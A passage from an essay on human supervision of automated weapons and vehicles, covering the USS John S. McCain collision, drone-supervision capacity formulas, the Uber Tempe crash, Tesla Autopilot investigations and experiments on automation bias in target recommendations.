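Montgomery draws on Scharre's book but objects to relying on a person as the last safeguard. She imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea with less than five seconds to stop supersonic missiles, too little time for its crew to approve a shot. She would rather make the machine predictable enough to trust. Her scenario shows the danger of requiring approval, but it doesn't resolve Scharre's worry about repeated errors, since a weapon can be predictable in tests and still fail when an enemy feeds it false signals. Hawley's objection to Scharre is stronger, because a poorly trained supervisor may approve the repeated errors too.

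High-reliability methods are also harder to apply in air defence than in air traffic control. Controllers handle real aircraft every day and soon see the results of their decisions, while US Patriot units fought only 11 engagements in the invasion. Patriot units can learn most from errors that kill nobody, such as the false tracks in Jordan, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait about them.

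## Control screens, alerts and the number of machines one person can supervise

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore while its crew tried to regain control of the steering, which had worked throughout. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The crew had about three minutes to work out the state of the steering from touch screens, which was not enough time. A weapon's supervisor could face the same problem.

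### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The Navy fitted the McCain with a new bridge system in 2016. The system reported so many steering faults, mostly false alarms, that the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, stopped trusting it, according to an investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica. The system issued 63 alerts in August 2017 alone.

In crowded waters Sanchez preferred backup manual mode, which turned off some of the automation. In the normal mode, steering passes from one console to another only if sailors at both press a button. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any console can take the steering alone, so that the crew can still steer from elsewhere if an attack destroys the bridge. Sanchez's distrust of the automation was reasonable, but it led him to choose a mode without a safeguard that he apparently did not know about.

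Shortly before 5:20 a.m. he noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the speed at the same time. He ordered a sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over speed control. The timeline below combines the account by Miller and colleagues with Singapore's official inquiry, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

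| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:20:40 | Steering moves to the lee helm | The steering has failed |
| About 5:22 | The lee helmsman reduces speed, but only the left propeller slows | Both propellers are slowing |
| 5:23:01 | A station at the back of the ship takes the steering, but a sailor on the bridge presses an override button and takes it back | The button sends steering to the back of the ship |
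| 5:23:27 | The station at the back regains the steering | The crew can now turn away |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker hits the McCain | |

Each console showed which station was in control, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print. The propellers were normally linked, so one control adjusted both. Transferring the speed control unlinked them, and someone had to tick a box to link them again. The lee helmsman remembered ticking it, but investigators found that the propellers had stayed unlinked. With the right propeller still driving hard, the ship swung left. Sanchez saw that the rudders were at zero and could not understand why the ship was turning.

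This was mode confusion, like that of the airline pilots who misread their autothrottle, but it affected a whole team. The helmsman could have fixed the first error by pressing the override button at his own console. That would have given him back the steering and probably prevented the collision, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

Nobody has established who moved the steering. Three sailors denied doing it, and the system's logs showed no malfunction. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which led to inadequate training and procedures. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen had received at most an hour of instruction. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. A Navy spokesman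 disputed that the system had played a major role and cited complacency and indifference, among other failings. But carelessness does not explain why the captain and his deputy also misread the situation. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the Navy's manual did not mention the box for linking the propellers.

The Navy ordered its destroyers with this system to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, the arrangement Sanchez had been trying to set up. It later made captains certify that their crews could transfer the controls. The NTSB recommended using the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

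*Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (USNI News, 2019) reports that the Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles after a survey of the fleet. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was responsible for the shipbuilding programme, called the existing controls "overly complex". With two levers, a sailor can see and feel whether the propellers are set alike. This deals well with the mismatched propellers, but levers alone do not show which console controls the steering.

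The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020 and meant to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. One of them, the USS Fitzgerald, was still waiting to be refitted in June 2023 (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). Engineers also wanted to put information such as the ship's heading in the same place on every screen. That would have helped on the McCain, where some sailors had come from a ship with different controls.

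### What a weapon's supervisor needs to see

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes two means of control that an interface gives operators. They can monitor the weapon, and they can deactivate or override it. US policy requires consoles to make the system's status clear. A supervisor needs at least five kinds of information, and crews in earlier accidents lacked each of them. The messages in the last column are illustrations.

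| Information | Earlier accident | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | In 2003 a Patriot officer apparently forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode | "Automatic: will fire if a launcher is set to ready" |
| Next action | Asiana's pilots did not expect the autothrottle to stop controlling speed | "Will fire at track 12 in 20 seconds" |
| Reason for the label | The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol | "Missile: flight path, no IFF reply" |
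| Reliability of the label | Patriot crews in Kuwait could not tell false missile tracks from real ones | "30 of the last 40 such labels here were false" |
| Failed sensors | 737 MAX pilots faced several alarms, none of which named the faulty sensor | "Left sensor disagrees with right" |

Knowing why the computer applied a label also helps a supervisor choose a useful check. If the computer labelled a track a missile partly because the track gave no IFF reply, another unanswered query adds little evidence. The supervisor would do better to ask another ship or check the flight routes.

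Reliability is the hardest of these to display accurately. Suppose a system correctly labels 95 per cent of missiles and wrongly labels 5 per cent of aircraft as missiles. In an exercise with equal numbers of each, a missile label is right 95 per cent of the time. In a war with 99 aircraft for every missile, it is right only about 16 per cent of the time. Most alarms are false for the same reason when real faults are rare. A screen that still showed "95 per cent" would mislead the crew, even though the software had not changed.

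A supervisor cannot work out a system's true error rate from one engagement. Somebody has to collect errors from many units. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "systemic oversight" to distinguish it from watching individual outputs in real time.

### Approval before action, or a veto after notice

Interface researchers often use the term "management by consent" for designs that keep a human in the loop. In "management by exception", the human is on the loop, and the machine notifies the human of each action before taking it. This is much faster than management by consent when the machine is right.

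Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto design with 12 people, most of whom had some military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. They trained for at least 90 minutes, then did two 30-minute sessions. One session had seven events that forced them to change the plan, and the other had 13.

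Three people used each of four designs. The first two displayed the attack schedule as a table or as a timeline. The third added recommendations for spreading out busy periods. In these three designs, the operator ordered each drone to arm and fire. In the fourth, when the rules of engagement allowed it, the computer displayed a box that gave the operator 30 seconds to veto the action, then did both by itself if there was no veto.

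In the same experiment, the veto design did best on several measures, but drones under it destroyed more friendly targets by mistake (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*). Although the overall score included a penalty for these errors, a buyer who compared only the scores could still have chosen the veto design.

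The group that received recommendations did worst. Its members became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. In the busier session, the veto group's advantage was statistically significant only over this group. The result suggests that more advice does not always help, although groups of three are too small to support a firm conclusion.

The experiment also did not test whether operators should approve orders proposed by the machine, since operators in the other groups gave the orders themselves. In an earlier simulated search for targets, people controlling several vehicles did better when the machine needed their consent than when they had a veto or manual control. So the better design probably depends on the task and on how much harm a wrong shot does compared with a late one.

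Operators who must approve each strike may still do so without thinking. A US delegation to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), pointed out that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. Having to press an approval button every few seconds could easily create this illusion.

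### Showing the machine's plan, reasoning and uncertainty

Since the 2010s, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have studied how much a software agent should reveal to the person working with it. Jessie Chen and her colleagues distinguished three levels of transparency. The first level shows the operator the agent's goals and proposed plan. The second adds the agent's reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes the agent predicts and how uncertain they are.

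Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested these levels in an experiment published in 2016. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, people made better decisions and trusted the agent more. Their response times and workload did not increase.

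A second Army experiment from the same year, by Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues, had a less encouraging result. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. A route-planning agent suggested changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw none of the agent's reasoning, another saw some, and a third saw more. Those who saw some reasoning rejected bad suggestions more often than those who saw none. Those who saw more performed worse than the middle group and showed more automation bias.

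The experiments used different tasks and added different information, so they do not directly contradict each other. Extra detail helps if it lets an operator see that a particular recommendation is wrong. Otherwise it takes time to read and may make a bad recommendation look well supported. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide would probably gain more from "no IFF reply" than from a long account of how the computer weighed a dozen factors.

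Machine learning makes this harder, because even the developers may be unable to explain an output briefly and accurately. Puscas supports displaying part of the process, for example on dashboards, but warns that these displays add complications and can weaken human control.

### Making people check before they approve

Some designers want to make checking compulsory through "cognitive forcing", in which the interface requires some active thought before a person can accept a recommendation. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) suggests that a weapon could require users to confirm through other sources that no civilians are near a target before they can approve an attack.

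He presents no test of the idea, but some civilian evidence supports it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran an online experiment with 199 people in which an AI system suggested how to make meals healthier. Some people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Participants in these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

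In Skitka's flying task, by contrast, the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no significant difference. People can ignore a reminder, but they have to complete a step that blocks the next action. They can still do it carelessly, and a crew that has ticked "no civilians" many times may tick it again without looking. Holland Michel's version is stronger because it requires evidence from another source, but the designer would have to ensure that the source was independent and that the crew could reach it in time.

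Checking everything also wears people out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases.

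Grading differs greatly from combat, and the workshops did not measure which approach caught the most errors. Concentrating on borderline cases would also have failed to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew thought it was clearly a missile. A sensible compromise might be to require an outside check for every type of engagement that has gone wrong before, and to spend the remaining time on doubtful tracks.

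### The fan-out formula

The time a check takes also limits how many machines one person can supervise. Robotics researchers estimate this limit, called fan-out, with a simple formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. If each drone can manage for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, the operator can help four others while the first flies by itself, so one person can supervise five drones. If the neglect time falls to 15 seconds, one person can supervise two.

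Neglect time is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and that level depends on the operator's job. A drone may follow its route for an hour without help but be able to select a target and attack within 15 seconds. Its neglect time is an hour if the operator only has to keep it on course, and at most 15 seconds if the operator has to stop a wrong attack. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that one person can fly 20 such drones, although the same person could check the targets of only two.

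The formula assumes identical, independent vehicles that need help one after another, and an operator who always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Drone needs attention sooner | 15 s | 15 s | 0 s | 2 |
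| Operator is slow to notice | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| A compulsory check takes 20 s | 60 s | 35 s | 0 s | 2.7, so 2 |

A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed a problem. In the experiment with four drones, unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent for the veto design and by up to 67 per cent for the others. They regarded even these reduced capacities as upper limits, and warned that a different task could change the results considerably.

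Simultaneous demands are particularly dangerous when drones attack unless the operator vetoes them. Suppose five drones signal planned attacks at the same moment, the operator has 30 seconds to object, and each target takes 15 seconds to check. The operator can check only two targets, so the other three drones attack without anyone having examined theirs, even though one operator could supervise five drones under the original formula. If the drones had to wait for approval, the last check would finish after 75 seconds, by which time some targets might have moved.

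### Supervising a swarm

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, so the operator can give an order to the group and let the machines divide the work. The fan-out formula fits swarms poorly because it assumes each vehicle needs individual attention.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested large swarms in a programme called OFFSET, which ended with a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of one team's "swarm commander", who was in charge of about 100 ground robots and drones at an urban training site. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

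This is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, at least for the length of an exercise. It is much weaker evidence that the same person could notice one of them attacking the wrong target. A commander who orders a group to search a building does not have to follow each robot, but someone supervising the group's targeting might have to examine every proposed attack.

If each of 100 armed robots proposed one attack an hour, and the supervisor took 15 seconds to check each proposal, the checks would take 25 minutes, or 42 per cent of the supervisor's time. With two proposals per robot, they would take 50 minutes, or 83 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Even one proposal per robot could be too many if most came in the first minutes of an assault. To keep up, the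 supervisor would need more people, slower robots, or permission to let some attacks go unchecked.

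## Drivers who supervise automated cars, 2016 to 2026

A driver using Tesla's Autopilot has much the same job as the supervisor of a weapon in automatic mode. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic until the driver intervenes. The driver is on the loop and has to catch mistakes that the car has usually failed to detect.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2 automation, in which the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the car monitors the road but may prompt the driver to take over, and at Level 4 it needs no human supervisor within a defined area or set of conditions.

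Automated cars provide far more experience to learn from than automated weapons do. Patriot units fought 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, while Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot covered about two million cars. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one killed a pedestrian there.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber wanted the system to drive unsupervised eventually, but it still had an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

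| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; label "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Label "other", assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label "bicycle", soon expected to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
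| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second braking delay begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

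A label that keeps changing is a good sign that the computer cannot reliably identify an object, and Uber could have used these changes to warn the operator. The tablet beside her displayed the route and the car's movement.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

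Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a dummy also suggested that the system would have avoided her or slowed the car considerably.

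### One operator instead of two

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

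Uber had good reason to expect distraction. The operator had completed the route 73 times, and research cited by the NTSB shows that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Its cars carried cameras that could have revealed more cases, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

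Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car also carried a second person, who logged unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made logging simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

A second person would probably have made it harder for the driver to watch television. It is less certain that that person would have spotted Herzberg, because the laptop also took attention away from the road. In Skitka's experiments, working in pairs did not significantly reduce errors.

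When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the cars to 25 mph. It removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor.

### What investigators found about Autopilot

Ordinary car owners driving Teslas made mistakes similar to those of the Uber operator, who was a paid employee with three weeks' training. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Autopilot crashes at Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, which killed the driver, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

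The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

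| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 135 crashes where the data showed the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Most therefore had time to act but did not. They had also passed Tesla's attention test, which in older cars relied on pressure on the steering wheel. An owner could fool that test by jamming an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs.

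Another 55 crashes in the detailed part of the review look like mode confusion. The driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Most of the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off its automatic steering, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

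The review is good evidence of how supervision fails, but not of how often. It covered only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers caught Autopilot's errors in time. There is also no reliable crash rate, despite the many miles driven, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record.

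### The 2023 recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Quartz reported that Tesla did not accept all of the regulator's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver. According to Teslarati, the update could also suspend a driver's use of automatic steering after repeated failures to pay attention.

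NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 per cent, as having received the update. It is much less clear whether the update made drivers more attentive. In February 2024 the testing organisation Consumer Reports covered the camera inside an updated Tesla and kept one hand on the wheel, and the car gave no warning. Two months later NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes since the update and its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if owners turned it on, and they could easily turn it off again. NHTSA appears not to have announced a result of the inquiry. Twenty crashes among two million cars could be consistent with a useful improvement or none, because nobody knows how many crashes to expect.

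Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla system that also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on federal records. Redactions in those records limit what outsiders can learn about the drivers or the software.

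### How long it takes to regain control

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a simulator by sounding an alarm while the car is driving itself and timing the driver's first response. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of just under three seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 90 metres in that time. Drivers who were holding a phone or looking away from the road took longer.

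Takeover times vary much more when nothing is urgent. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. An operator as slow as the slowest driver would use up most of the 30-second veto period in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment before starting to check the target.

In a 2013 study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

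All these times overstate how quickly a Level 2 driver would respond, because an alarm had already warned the drivers that something was wrong. In Tempe, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact. A driver who gets no useful alarm has to notice the hazard unaided, and becomes less likely to do so as the drive goes on. In 2018, Eric Greenlee and colleagues asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. By the end, they were detecting about 30 per cent fewer hazards than at the beginning, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

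Drivers' habits also change over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, and researchers from MIT followed 20 drivers. After a month with a system that controlled both steering and speed, the drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. The group was small, but the result suggests that a supervisor's performance in a first trial may be misleadingly good.

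### What a camera can detect

A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes is a better check on attention than a steering-wheel sensor, because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a message. In road tests by the American Automobile Association in 2022, camera-based systems warned inattentive drivers sooner than wheel-based ones, but testers found ways to cheat both.

How a car responds to inattention matters too. It can warn more insistently, slow down, or lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. In 2024 the IIHS assessed the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems, including both driver monitoring and these responses, and rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

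There is reasonable evidence that cameras can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but less that they prevent crashes. Cameras also cannot detect whether drivers understand what they see. A similar device in an air-defence station might have detected that an operator had stopped following the aircraft, which CNA thought had happened before the F/A-18 shootdown. It would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the air-defence crew was watching the screen and believed what it showed.

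### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that after accidents with automated systems, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this because the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

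Four car crashes, including the one in Tempe, allow a rough test of the idea. In Gardena, California, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people in another car. In Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was using Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In Katy, Texas, a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman inside.

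| Crash | Person at the wheel | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' probation | Uber settled with the family; prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Settled with the plaintiffs | Jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million; appeal pending |
| Gardena, 2019 | Pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter; probation | No criminal charges against Tesla |
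| Katy, 2026 | Charged with manslaughter | Federal investigations opened |

The criminal cases fit Elish's pattern, since prosecutors charged only the people at the wheel. The civil case does not fit it, because the Key Largo jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee. Punitive damages made up $200 million of the award against Tesla. The jury decided that the design and introduction of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver's conduct. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

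The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn that judgment or reduce the punitive damages, and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also wants it overturned. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* (2026) reported that another appeals court undid a consumer class action in a separate dispute over Tesla's claims about self-driving.

Elish's description of an operator with little control also fits some of these drivers poorly. The driver in Katy told police that the self-driving software was on. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed. If that finding holds, the automation may have had little to do with the death. The Tempe operator also had real control, and chose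 to watch a programme instead of the road.

Still, she had no say in the braking delay, the missing alert or the removal of her colleague. Nobody who made those decisions faced a criminal penalty, so the blame may be unevenly shared even if her conviction was fair.

After the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, senior officers overruled or declined to follow recommendations to censure or reprimand individuals. The operators therefore mostly escaped formal punishment, as did the officials who had shaped their training and equipment. Armed forces investigate and discipline their own people, and a finding against an operator can reflect badly on whoever trained them. Responsibility under the law of war is a separate question.

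### Where the comparison with weapons fails

When an automated car's software is uncertain, the car can often slow down or stop. Stopping is not always safe. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns cars that had come to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. But a car's designers can usually find a cautious response that protects both the occupants and everyone else. When Uber removed its braking delay, it reported no increase in false alarms at its cars' new, lower speed. By contrast, holding fire with an air-defence weapon may protect a friendly aircraft but let a missile hit the weapon's own crew.

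A safe way to stop also makes it easier to run a car without a supervisor. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals but can at least try to pull over when they cannot handle a situation. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

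In other respects drivers have the easier job. Normally nobody is trying to deceive them, and they can see the road through the windscreen without relying on the car's sensors. An attentive operator in Tempe could have seen Herzberg under the street lights, however the software had classified her. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the aircraft and had a symbol on a screen and an unanswered IFF query.

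## Whether people overrule a wrong target recommendation, 2004 to 2026

Armed forces increasingly use target-recommendation software. A person decides whether to attack, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. Keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person rejects wrong recommendations. Researchers have used simulations to test whether people do this, and there are disputed accounts of how people reviewed targets under pressure in the wars in Gaza and Iran.

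### Choosing which missile to redirect

The US Navy's newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can receive a new target after launch. If an urgent target appears, an operator has to choose which missile to divert, based on each missile's position, fuel and original task. In 2004 Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, described a test of software for this decision. One version only narrowed the options, while another also recommended a missile. People decided faster when the recommendation was correct, but when it was wrong they chose less accurately than people who had only the narrowed list.

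In a later simulation of Tomahawk strike planning, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their general approach to the problem did not change significantly.

Participants in the 2004 test chose a missile for a target that someone else had already selected. A poor choice could waste a missile or make it arrive too late, but would not by itself send it at the wrong people. The test is therefore better evidence of how to present options than of whether operators would notice a misidentified target. A single recommended answer seems to discourage people from comparing alternatives.

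### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) tested whether knowing about AI affects how much people rely on it. They gave an aircraft-identification task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned which features marked an aircraft as friendly or hostile and practised on five images with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some with their features partly or completely hidden.

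After most answers, participants saw a recommendation and could then keep their answer or switch. The experimenters described the recommendation's source as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether each recommendation was right.

They switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an AI, people who knew little about the technology and people who knew the most both switched less often than those in between. The table gives the estimated chance of switching.

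| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias and the low starting point as aversion to algorithms, a form of too little trust. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the recommendation was right about half the time. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

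A better test is whether people switched to the right answer or away from it. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose with their AI background, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests that knowledge helped weaker participants decide when to accept advice. However, the sample included few real experts, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

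Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, and the rate was about the same whether or not the AI had finished testing. Those with perfect practice scores switched about 20 per cent of the time when the AI had finished testing and 16 per cent when it had not. Telling operators how reliable a system is may therefore have the least effect on those who most need to know.

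In combat, trusting a system too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much, as it might have been for the Patriot officers who stopped believing their screens in April 2003.

### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) built a simulated drone mission in which the AI's advice was worthless. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried.

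A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants received no feedback after each round on whether they had been right.

| Result | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
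| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

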